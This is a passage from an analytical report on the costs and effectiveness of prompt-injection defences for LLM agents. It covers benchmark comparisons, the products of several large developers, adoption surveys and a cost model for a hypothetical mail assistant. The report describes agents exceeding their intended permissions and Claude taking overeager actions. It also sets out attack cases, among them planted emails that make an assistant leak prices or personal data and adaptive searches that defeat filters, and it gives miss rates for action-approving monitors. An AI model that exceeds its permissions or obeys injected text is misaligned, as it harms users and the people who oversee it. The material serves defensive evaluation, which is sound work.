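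The averages that He and colleagues report exclude tokens used by any helper models. With Gemini, CaMeL used 10.6 times as many input tokens and 28 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. With Llama, it used 3.9 times as many input tokens and 6.9 times as many output tokens.

At the invented token prices used earlier, the median figures from CaMeL's designers would add $107 a day to the cost of the mail assistant's 2,000 replies. Wen and colleagues' ratio would add about $390, and He and colleagues' Gemini ratios would add about $925. The company should measure CaMeL's average token use on its own mail before relying on any of these estimates.

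### How fair the comparisons are

All three teams had an interest in showing that their new defence beat existing ones. They also knew some of the competing defences better than others. Three of the four people who built AgentSys also worked on DRIFT and PIGuard, so they probably found those easier to run than CaMeL.

Some AgentDyn results look wrong for reasons unrelated to security. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the undefended agent completed 70% of tasks. Adding "prompt sandwiching", which reinforces the user's request around outside text, reduced this to 15%. With GPT-4o-mini, the same technique slightly raised the completion rate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the undefended agent completed only 5% of tasks, and adding Prompt Guard 2 raised this to 27%. A filter has no obvious way to make an agent five times as successful on clean data, so these runs may have differed in some other way.

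ActGuard's prompt also instructs the agent to keep using tools until it has finished the user's task. This instruction could raise the agent's completion rate even if the security checks did nothing. Running an undefended agent with the same instruction would show how much of ActGuard's advantage comes from its prompt.

The main comparisons all use fixed attacks, which overstate how well filters work. He et al. therefore ran an automated search for successful attacks on 61 AgentDojo cases, with up to 200 tries for each. With Gemini as the main model, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 5% to 52%. The rate against PromptArmor, a research filter that uses an LLM to remove suspected injections, rose from zero to 30%. The rate against AttriGuard rose from zero to only 7%, and raising the limit to 500 tries did not increase it further.

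Every successful attack on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to say that more information was available there, and the agent treated the visit as a useful step in the user's task. AttriGuard might therefore have more trouble with attacks on the mail assistant that resemble normal work, such as a request for current prices. He et al. did not run this search against CaMeL or IPIGuard.

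Wen and colleagues also tested AgentSys with an automated search that keeps rewriting the injection, which raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 2.1%. Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard by repeating the injection many times and by telling ActGuard's second model to approve it. Neither attack raised the success rate, but both are much weaker tests than an automated search.

Most of the models are also old or small. Defences prevent fewer attacks as models improve, but they may still block as many ordinary tasks. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini followed 51.1% of the AgentDyn attacks, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest model, followed only 5.4%. A defence for DeepSeek could therefore prevent at most 5.4% of these fixed attacks from succeeding, but ActGuard reduced ordinary task completion from 70% to 60%, and DRIFT reduced it to 34%.

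### Which results repeat and which reverse

CaMeL allowed no successful attacks in any of these tests, and it used the most tokens wherever the studies measured token use. The absence of successful attacks is informative on AgentDojo, where CaMeL still completed a reasonable number of tasks. It is much less informative on AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks and so may also have been unable to carry out an attack.

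Some classifiers also consistently disrupt ordinary tasks. In all three studies, ProtectAI and PIGuard each reduced the number of completed AgentDojo tasks by at least 30%. Liu found that ProtectAI wrongly flagged 30% of clean AgentDojo results, which helps explain this.

Prompt Guard roughly halved the success of fixed attacks on AgentDojo with both Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, but the evidence on how it affects task completion is mixed. He and colleagues found that it reduced completion by 17 percentage points with Gemini, while Wang and colleagues measured a slight improvement with GPT-4o-mini. Liu found that Prompt Guard 2 rarely flagged clean tool results, which fits Wang and colleagues' result better.

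Progent's token use also varies between studies. In Wen and colleagues' test, it used 3.2 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, it used only slightly more tokens and ran in 79% of the undefended agent's time. That review attributes the shorter running time to early refusals, and Progent completed fewer than 30% of the review's tasks. The two teams may also have created the permission rules differently. Rules written in advance use no tokens while the agent runs, but asking a model to write them does use tokens.

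The same test included tasks in which the agent had to choose its next action based on what it read. Progent nearly eliminated attacks that made the agent call the wrong tool, but it gave little protection against attacks that changed a tool's inputs or misled the agent about a condition. In the mail assistant, such an attack could put the wrong price in an otherwise permitted reply.

### Which costs the studies leave out

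*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* compares five benchmarks for prompt injection. All five measure attack success, and four also measure completed tasks. None includes time, tokens or money in its standard scores, so a team can publish a good result without measuring how much of these its defence uses.

The review also classifies 41 published defences by what they require. Of these, 33 need extra computation, including 18 that rely on an additional LLM. Seven require major changes to the agent's structure, and ten need human involvement, for example to write rules or approve data transfers. These categories are useful for planning, but they don't measure how many hours the work will take.

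The review's own tests measured time and tokens, but not for any classifier filter. Task Shield, which uses another LLM to check whether each action serves the user's task, took 3.1 times as long as the undefended agent. MELON, which runs the agent again with the user's request hidden and compares the tool calls, took 1.9 times as long and used 2.1 times as many input tokens.

An attacker can also deliberately make a defence do more work. None of the 41 defences protects against attacks that make the agent slow or unavailable. When Wang and colleagues repeated an injection many times, ActGuard had to run so many checks and corrections that some tasks reached the benchmark's limit on attempts. An attacker could slow the mail assistant down with long emails full of injections, even if none of the injections stole the prices.

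The three comparisons don't measure engineering time, rule maintenance or the work of reviewing alarms. For the mail assistant, a filter with a 0.5% false positive rate would create about $1,000 of review work a day, which is more than the highest of the three estimates for CaMeL's extra tokens.

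## What companies have adopted

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic combine several kinds of defence in their products. Simple architectural measures, such as blocking a known way of leaking data, come as standard. The strictest measures are optional, experimental or simpler than the design their developers intend.

All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says that choices about memory, tool authorisation and delegation between agents do a lot to contain or amplify an agent's weaknesses. Each company's own posts are the best record of what it has built, but they are weaker evidence of how well the defences work.

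### Microsoft

In July 2025, Microsoft described techniques that it uses internally and offers to customers. They include a filter called Prompt Shields and a method called Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. Developers can put a random marker before and after the text, insert a special character between the words, or convert the text into an encoding such as base64. They also tell the model in the system prompt not to follow any instructions in the marked text. Spotlighting is probabilistic. Microsoft says its three modes differ in how easy they are to build, how well they protect and how much they disrupt the model's work.

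Microsoft doesn't expect these measures to stop every injection, and it designs its products so that a successful one does no harm. It compares this to the protections in ordinary software that keep memory bugs from being exploited. EchoLeak got past the filter in Microsoft 365 Copilot that same year, which supports this approach.

Copilot's architectural defences include sensitivity labels, which customers can put on files to control which data Copilot uses. Customers can also stop it from summarising certain labelled files altogether. These controls are deterministic, but they protect only the files that somebody has labelled correctly.

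Microsoft also uses fixed rules to block known ways of leaking data. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could steal data through an image link, Microsoft blocked that method, then looked for variants and blocked other methods, including certain untrusted links. Where neither detection nor a fixed rule is enough, Microsoft requires the user's consent. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that this makes the product less convenient.

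Microsoft still listed FIDES as a research project in July 2025. Ten months later, it released FIDES in Agent Framework, where it is still experimental and off by default. Microsoft recommends it for agents that read outside content and have tools an attacker could misuse, such as one for sending email. It advises against FIDES when all inputs and outputs are trusted, when the worst possible result is a wrong answer, or when labelling would slow down a prototype. The mail assistant clearly fits Microsoft's criteria for using FIDES.

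Microsoft claims in the same post that most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of allowed actions. It gives no data for this, and it is promoting an alternative to both.

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, an undated guide for customers, recommends ten measures, including critic agents that audit inputs and outputs and software that looks for risky sequences of tool calls. It warns of added delay, false positives, continual tuning and the need to coordinate engineering, security and product teams. The guide doesn't quantify any of these drawbacks, so a company can't use it to decide which measures to leave out.

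### Google

Chrome's agent can click, type and move between websites on a user's behalf. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes how Google planned to protect the agent, which was then in preview.

The planning model in Google's agent reads web pages, so an injection can influence it. Google trains the model on known attacks and uses spotlighting. A classifier also checks every page the agent reads and can prevent actions based on content it has flagged. It runs in parallel with the planner, which should keep the added delay small.

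Before each action, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't inject instructions into it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. The critic filters actions, but keeping web content away from it is an architectural choice. Parker notes that the critic has less context than the planner and a simpler task.

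Google's design also limits which websites the agent may touch during a task. The software keeps two lists of origins, which are roughly websites:

- **Read-only origins** can supply content to the model, but the agent can't click or type there.
- **Read-writable origins** are sites where the agent can do both.

Suppose a user asks the agent to order the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket's site read-writable. The browser wouldn't pass the model an advertisement embedded from another site, and a hijacked agent couldn't open the user's webmail, because webmail is on neither list.

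These limits are only partly deterministic. Ordinary browser code can enforce the lists, but when the planner tries to visit a new site, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. A convincing enough pretext could therefore get a malicious site onto a list. An attacker might also be able to post on a site that is already listed, such as in a product review.

Google started with a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable origins. Parker says it is hard to find the right balance before seeing how the restrictions affect real tasks, and that Google will adjust them to reduce unnecessary friction. This is a rare case of a company saying publicly that it held back part of an architectural defence to protect usefulness.

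Some of Chrome's other rules are fixed. To prevent leaks, software restricts the web addresses that the model generates to known, public ones. The agent also needs the user's permission to visit listed sensitive sites, such as banks, or to sign in with a stored password, which the model can't read. Confirmation for purchases and messages is less certain. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before them, and that Google is still improving the accuracy of its checks.

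Google pays up to $20,000 to outsiders who demonstrate a breach of these boundaries. Parker's account contains no attack success rates, so it doesn't show how much any single layer contributes.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has been the most direct about the limits of filters. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that "AI firewalls" that classify incoming text usually miss them. It says detecting such an attack is as difficult as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

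Its example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email looks like a follow-up to a meeting about company restructuring. Among ordinary action items, it claims that the recipient's assistant is authorised to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. A filter strict enough to flag this email in the mail assistant would probably also flag real messages from HR.

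OpenAI treats an agent like a customer service worker. A company knows that some customers will lie to get refunds, so it limits how much one worker can refund. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls they would place on a human in the agent's position.

ChatGPT's main control of this kind is Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to page visits in Deep Research, its research agent, and in its Atlas browser. Safe Url doesn't need to recognise the injection, so it is closer to an architectural defence than to a filter on incoming text. OpenAI doesn't claim that Safe Url detects every leak, and says that most of the attacks it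 knows of fail earlier because the model refuses.

Users can reduce the risk further by giving up some functions. Fortune (2025) describes two such options in Atlas. In logged-out mode, the agent works without the user's passwords. In Watch mode, the user has to confirm sensitive actions such as sending messages or making payments. OpenAI also recommends giving the agent specific instructions, because vague requests make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company uses an automated system to attack its own browser agent, then patches the weaknesses it finds.

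The strictest option is Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans in February 2026 and extended to personal and small business accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls it deterministic. ChatGPT can then read only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Users lose a lot in return:

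- live web access and images in responses
- Deep Research and Agent Mode
- live connections to other services
- file downloads and network access in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace

Lockdown Mode reduces the ways a prompt injection can send a user's data out, but it doesn't keep out every injection. A stored web page can still contain one and cause a false answer. Administrators can also keep selected apps, and selected actions within them, available for work that depends on them, but each exception could again give an attacker a way to steal data.

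OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode is for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users don't need it. For everyone else, it labels certain features "Elevated Risk", including network access for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI concedes that existing safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of these features. The labels take almost no work to build, and they leave users to decide whether to accept the risk.

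### Anthropic

Anthropic's browser product already had filters for what the model reads and what it does. Claude Code now has a similar pair, called auto mode, which replaces most requests for human approval. Anthropic describes how it works:

1. A tool returns a file or web page, and a probe scans it. If the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning but still passes the text to Claude.
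2. Claude proposes an action. Fixed rules allow common harmless ones, such as reading a file or editing one in the project folder.
3. A classifier reviews the remaining actions. It first gives a one-word verdict, and only if that verdict is "block" does it reason at length before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

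The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not tool results or Claude's explanations. The attacker's text therefore can't reach it directly, and a hijacked Claude can't use explanations to persuade it to approve an action. Chrome's critic uses the same idea.

Anthropic tested both steps of the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft.

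| | Harmless actions blocked | Excessive actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes most false alarms but also leads the classifier to approve some dangerous actions. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only about nine misses.

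A 0.4% false positive rate is much less disruptive here than in a filter on incoming mail. A classifier with that rate would wrongly block eight of the mail assistant's 2,000 daily replies, while a filter on all incoming items with a 0.5% rate raises 500 false alarms. Auto mode also sends a false alarm back to the model, which usually finds another route, so many of them take no human time. Anthropic measured the rate on coding work, so whether it would hold for emails is unknown.

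Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview for its Team plan, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, although Anthropic had hoped in August to change this within about a month.

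Anthropic says it made the change because people had stopped reviewing commands carefully, or at all. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed certain commands without asking. Most of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. Anthropic also says it tuned the classifier mainly to catch overeager or mistaken actions by Claude, because it had real examples of them. Protection against prompt injection was a further benefit.

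Auto mode's filter uses a small number of extra tokens for each tool call. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on individual and Team plans for these tokens.

Anthropic's headline overstates the evidence that auto mode prevents injections. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three recent Claude models in auto mode on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. But with all permission checks switched off, the models resisted all but about two of 2,160 attempts on their own, an average attack success rate of 0.09%, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop.

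The same test is more informative about Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review, Codex's own reviewing mode, so Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two thirds. But a competitor paid for the test, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

The safety company Apollo Research ran a better test of Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic had no access to some of the attacks in the second round, so memorisation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

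### Has anyone adopted CaMeL or the dual-model design?

In August 2026, SC Media published a Sophos-sponsored article claiming that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model design. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs its tool calls. The article names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and adds that no production-grade implementation of CaMeL exists.

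Three of the systems above are similar enough to these designs to test the claim. They differ in which component they protect from untrusted text.

| System | Does the model that chooses actions read untrusted text? | Component that never receives it directly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No | The planner | Research |
| FIDES in Agent Framework | No, with the default settings | The planner | Experimental and optional since May 2026 |
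| Chrome's agent | Yes | The critic that approves actions | Design published December 2025 |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Yes | The classifier that approves actions | Default on some plans since August 2026 |

Parker says that the dual-model design and CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic, the model that checks actions. But Google isolated only the critic and left the planner exposed. An injection can still change what the planner tries to do, and the defence then depends on the critic detecting the change, which makes it probabilistic, unlike CaMeL's.

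In the mail assistant, suppose the employee types, "Answer this email," and a hidden sentence in the fake supplier's email makes the assistant put contract prices in the reply. An isolated checker receives the employee's request and the proposed reply but not the supplier's email, so it can't tell whether the supplier openly asked for those prices. Sending prices to a supplier is normal, so a checker that blocked this reply would also block many legitimate ones. Anthropic accepts a version of this problem in Claude Code, where the classifier can't tell whether Claude found a job number in a tool result or made it up.

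FIDES is a closer match to the dual-model design, because its default settings protect the planner. It had been available for about three months when the SC Media article appeared, so the design was already offered outside research papers. But FIDES is an experimental part of a toolkit, not of a finished agent.

The claim is therefore correct for Claude Code, whose planner reads tool results directly. It is also correct for production-grade software if Microsoft's label is accurate. For the other four products, the article is the only support for the claim. These products change quickly, so a team choosing one should check its current documentation.

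According to the article, most harnesses include a sandbox, but many, including Claude Code, leave it off by default. The agent OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but only if users turn this on, and the container is "not a perfect security boundary", according to its documentation.

None of the companies explains in its posts why its main products lack a full dual-model design. Plausible reasons are that CaMeL completes fewer tasks and uses more tokens, and that web tasks are hard to plan in advance, but these are inferences. The reasons the companies do give concern friction, upkeep and reviewer fatigue.

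### Teams outside the large developers

Few companies that build on other people's models have published detailed accounts of their defences. One of the more useful accounts is *Engineering trust*, a March 2026 Help Net Security article by a security lead for Fitbit's personal health coach, an agent that works with users' health data.

The article recommends starting with architecture. An agent that only needs step counts shouldn't be able to change medical records, sensitive actions should require human approval, and every action should carry the identity of the user who requested it. On top of this, a filter stops malicious input before the main agent processes it.

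The security lead writes that the delay from extra layers often concerns engineering teams and leadership, and therefore suggests using a small, fast model as the filter instead of a large one. The article doesn't say how many milliseconds of delay a team would tolerate or which of these defences Fitbit has deployed.

The suggested model is Protect AI's open classifier. In Liu's tests, version 2 raised many false alarms on clean tool results. A team that chose the classifier for its speed could lose far more time to false alarms than it saved through lower latency.

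According to the SC Media article, Sophos has also adopted one architectural defence, a reusable component it built for credential isolation. The component is similar to a published design that uses the password manager 1Password.

Anthropic names four customers that use auto mode in production. Adobe uses it for an agent that builds and checks pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and Nuro, a self-driving company, uses it for research agents that work overnight. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees so it no longer has to maintain lists of permitted commands by hand. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted it because constant permission prompts were leading engineers to turn off permission checks entirely.

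These reasons are documented, but Anthropic chose the customers and interprets the results generously. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, which Anthropic considers evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Most of the blocks could therefore be false alarms, and nobody can tell without knowing how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, developers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions, but developers who choose it may have been more productive anyway.

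The new default created a compliance problem for some companies. Hightower (2026), an engineer who writes a newsletter on agent software, points out that a company may have promised its auditors that a developer approves every action. On the affected plans, that stopped being true for new sessions on 14 August unless somebody had set a different default.

Security vendors tend to recommend the layer they sell. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, from October 2026, Madhu Shashanka of the data security firm Concentric AI argues that injection detection reduces the rate of bad outcomes but never to zero, while an agent can't leak a file it can't read. He recommends correcting overly broad file permissions before connecting an assistant. This advice suits his employer's business, but it is also sound for the mail assistant.

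### What surveys say

Surveys of adoption are plentiful but weak. Most come from companies with something to sell, and they rarely ask about prompt injection specifically.

One widely repeated figure is that AI agents have exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. Snowflake's *AI Security*, for example, attributes it to a 2026 study by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. That study is *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the Alliance released on 15 April. According to its press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), the Alliance surveyed 445 IT and security professionals online in September and November 2025, so the figure describes 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

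The 53% figure doesn't measure prompt injection, because an agent can exceed its permissions without any attacker, as Claude did in Anthropic's examples of overeager behaviour. In the press release, Zenity's chief executive calls such violations routine for nine in ten organisations. He apparently counts everyone except the 8% who said their agents never exceed their permissions, which would include people who didn't know.

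Five days later, the Alliance published a second survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations let agents do low-risk tasks alone but have a human review riskier actions, which is a different measure from the 53% in the first survey. Another 24% keep a human involved in most tasks, and 13% run agents fully autonomously. The survey had 418 respondents in January 2026, and another vendor, Token Security, paid for it and helped write the questions.

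The two surveys also differ on incident rates. In the Zenity survey, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, while 65% of those in the Token Security survey reported an agent-related incident. A few months of growth might explain part of the gap, but differences in wording and in who responded could explain it equally well.

In a survey of 252 technical decision-makers by the investment firm Georgian, 14% reported a prompt injection or jailbreak in the past 12 months, while 40% reported that a model's invented answer had caused a business error. Companies may be spending their money on preventing invented answers because they encounter them more often, though these figures don't establish that. Some injections will also have gone unnoticed.

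Two surveys asked whether companies have bought or deployed defences against prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that 34.7% of organisations had dedicated ones, based on a survey of 100 technical decision-makers. The rest either hadn't bought any or couldn't confirm that they had, so the true share may be higher. (Exactly 100 answers can't produce 34.7%, so the number who answered this question must have been slightly different.)

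The consulting firm BCG found a lower share, reporting that fewer than 20% of companies had adopted prompt injection detection. BCG and the research network GLG surveyed 302 security executives in March 2026, but BCG's slides show that only 70 answered the question about controls. Fewer than 20% therefore means fewer than 14 companies, and the margin of error is about nine percentage points. BCG also reports that companies with more of these controls suffered less serious harm, but those companies probably differ in other ways too, such as the size of their security budgets.

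Some companies may be relying on older tools, such as web application firewalls, to stop prompt injection. In a survey by the security vendor Check Point, reported by TechInformed, only 22% of respondents rated these firewalls effective against prompt injection, and 71% had more false positives than before. The firewalls look for attacks on ordinary websites, so the result is weak evidence about filters designed for language models.

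None of these surveys measured how many companies use a dual-model design or information-flow control. The closest data come from a Token Security survey question about what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. Only 11% of respondents said their systems block the action automatically, while 24% said the action has to be logged and 38% said it needs human approval. Human approval, the most common of these safeguards, failed to stop most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

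## Working out which defence pays for a given system

A company can compare defences by adding up what each would cost in a year, including the damage from attacks that still succeed:

$$\text{yearly cost} = \frac{B}{T} + R + F + U + E$$

$B$ is the cost of building the defence, and $T$ is the number of years the system will run. $R$ is the yearly running cost, including upkeep, $F$ is the cost of handling false alarms, and $U$ is the value of the tasks that the system can no longer complete. $E$ is the expected loss:

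$$E = c \times q \times L$$

Here $c$ is the number of attack campaigns a year, where a campaign is everything one attacker sends to achieve one goal. $q$ is the chance that a campaign gets past the filter and the model obeys it, causing a harmful action. $L$ is again the average loss per success. Counting campaigns works better than counting emails, because an attacker who needs 50 emails to steal the contract prices still steals them only once.

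### Why separate success rates can't simply be multiplied

It is tempting to estimate $q$ by measuring the filter and the model separately and multiplying the results. That works only if each rate describes the attacks that got through the previous step:

$$q = P(\text{passes}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{passes}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{passes, obeyed})$$

*LLMail-Inject* shows how large the error can be. In the contest's first phase, the organisers recorded what the model did with each email even when a defence had flagged it. Of the 183,000 flagged emails, 11.7% made the model do everything the attacker wanted, compared with 1.7% of the 180,000 unflagged ones. Rewording an email to avoid detection apparently often weakened its effect on the model, though some of the gap may arise because the counts pool several models and defences.

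About half of all emails passed, and 6.7% of all emails worked on the model. Multiplying these rates gives 3.3%, four times the true success rate of 0.8%.

When a system combines several defences, an estimate can instead overstate their protection. In one of the contest's harder tasks, teams had to make GPT-4o-mini send out a figure from somebody else's email. Of the teams that tried each defence, 60% eventually beat Microsoft's text classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat a detector that reads the model's activations, and 32% beat an LLM judge. Multiplying these rates gives about 4%, but 17% of the teams that tried beat all the defences at once. Each rate already includes the difficulty of fooling GPT-4o-mini, so the multiplication counts that difficulty four times. The rates also aren't independent, because a team skilled enough to beat one defence is more likely to beat the others.

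A company should therefore estimate $q$ by attacking the complete system and counting the campaigns that cause harm. It also has to decide how long an attacker would keep trying. On average, successful teams made 89 submissions before first beating the text classifier and 506 before first beating the judge.

### Four options for the mail assistant

Suppose the company is choosing between these options:

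- **Filter only:** a small classifier checks incoming mail, and staff review every alarm.
- **Restricted permissions only:** the assistant can reply only to the sender, and only if an employee has approved that address.
- **Both:** the company uses the filter and the permission rule together.
- **Dual-model rebuild:** the company replaces the agent with a design like CaMeL, including policies on who may read each item.

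CaMeL has lost fewer tasks with newer models. With OpenAI's o3, it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to figures collected in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The calculation uses this gap of seven percentage points.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copied injections | 3,285 a year, one email each | Assumed |
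| Targeted campaigns | 24 a year, 15 emails each | Assumed |
| Chance that an attack works on the model | 0.2% for one email, 2.0% within 15 | Measured for Claude Opus 5 |
| Loss per success | $20,000 | Assumed |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | Measured by Liu for one filter on ordinary prose |
| Successes the filter prevents | 80% of copied, 10% of targeted | Assumed; 10% is close to Nasr and colleagues' results for three filters |
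| Time to review an alarm or write a reply | 3 minutes, at $40 an hour | Assumed |
| Replies the permission rule blocks | 100 a day | Assumed |
| Loss the permission rule prevents | 90% | Assumed |
| Extra replies the rebuild fails to complete | 140 of 2,000 a day | Measured gap for CaMeL, assumed volume |
| Loss the rebuild prevents | 98% | Assumed |
| Extra tokens for the rebuild | $39,000 a year | Measured ratio, assumed prices |
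| Build cost, spread over four years | Filter $20,000, permissions $40,000, rebuild $240,000 | Assumed |
| Yearly upkeep | Filter $20,000, permissions $10,000, rebuild $30,000 | Assumed |

These inputs produce the following yearly costs, in thousands of dollars:

| | No defence | Filter | Permissions | Both | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Running and upkeep | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 69 |
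| False alarms | 0 | 73 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Lost tasks | 0 | 0 | 73 | 73 | 102 |
| Expected loss | 141 | 35 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **141** | **133** | **107** | **194** | **234** |
| **Total with a weaker model** | **2,067** | **579** | **300** | **239** | **273** |

The last row uses assumed attack success rates of 3% with one email and 20% within 15 emails, roughly what published tests found for two recent OpenAI models. Both rows probably overstate the danger from copied attacks, because the attacks in those tests were stronger than most of those Google found on the web.

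With the resistant model, permissions alone are cheapest, because adding the filter costs $98,000 and prevents only about $11,000 of further loss. With the weaker model, using both is cheapest, because many more attacks reach the permission rule.

The rebuild isn't the cheapest option in either row. *CapLite* (2026) describes a cheaper design of this type, which matched CaMeL's completion rate on 15 small models at less than a fifth of the token cost, with no successful attacks. But even if the extra tokens were free, the rebuild would cost $195,000 a year with the resistant model, mostly in lost tasks and engineering.

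### Which changes reverse the ranking

Starting from the case with the resistant model, each of these changes makes a different option cheapest:

| Change to one input | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| The permission rule blocks more than about 135 replies a day | Filter |
| The filter's false positive rate is below about 0.065% | Filter |
| The loss per success is below about $15,000 | No defence |
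| The loss per success is between about $185,000 and $1.2 million | Both |
| The loss per success is above about $1.2 million | Rebuild |

The choice between a filter and permissions is very sensitive to small changes. For example, having an LLM judge recheck the alarms, as in the two-stage filter described earlier, could cut the false positive rate to 0.05% and lower the total cost of the filter option to about $97,000. The filter's weakness against targeted campaigns matters less here. Preventing 80% of them instead of 10% would lower the total by only $7,000, because the model already resists most campaigns of 15 emails.

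The type of attack can also change the result. *ConfGuard* (2026) puts dollar costs on a defence for an agent that plans factory maintenance. Under one combined attack, the defended agent cost $55 per decision and the undefended one $1,065. But an attack that made the defended agent hand its decisions to people cost $43 per decision in staff time that produced no useful maintenance. An attacker could do something similar to the mail assistant by sending 1,000 harmless emails that look like injections, which would take reviewers 50 hours to clear.

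### When a flagged email is worth blocking

A filter doesn't have to block everything it flags. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, derive a threshold for deciding. If a suspicious passage has probability $\alpha$ of being an attack, removing it is cheaper than keeping it when

$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}$$

$C_{\text{fid}}$ is the cost of losing a harmless passage, and $C_{\text{sec}}$ is the expected cost of giving the model a malicious one. In the mail assistant, losing a harmless email costs $2, the price of three minutes of an employee's time. A malicious email costs $40 on average, because it has a 0.2% chance of causing a $20,000 loss. Blocking flagged emails is therefore worthwhile if more than 2/42 of them, or about 5%, are malicious. The filter flags eight malicious and 100 clean emails a day, so about 7% of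 flagged emails are malicious and blocking them is just worthwhile.

The permission rule prevents 90% of the loss, so a malicious email costs only $4 on average and the threshold rises to 33%. The company should then let flagged mail through and only log it. Logging adds about $25,000 a year to the cost of the permission rule, while blocking and reviewing would add $87,000. With the weaker model, the threshold is about 3% even behind the permission rule, so blocking pays again.

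These figures are averages over all flagged mail. An email with an unusually high score may be worth blocking even when most flagged emails aren't, provided the company has checked how often emails with such scores are attacks.

### New systems, existing systems and closed products

The rebuild's cost depends on whether the company already has an agent. If it doesn't, it has to pay for one anyway. If an ordinary agent would cost $160,000, the dual-model design adds only $80,000, and the annual cost of the rebuild option falls from $234,000 to $194,000, the same as using both a filter and permissions. If the company has an agent but plans to replace it in a year, the whole $240,000 counts towards that year's cost.

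Many defences don't require rebuilding the agent. Of the 41 reviewed in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, 22 plug into an existing agent, eight change how it structures its prompts, and four replace the main model. The other seven need large changes to the agent.

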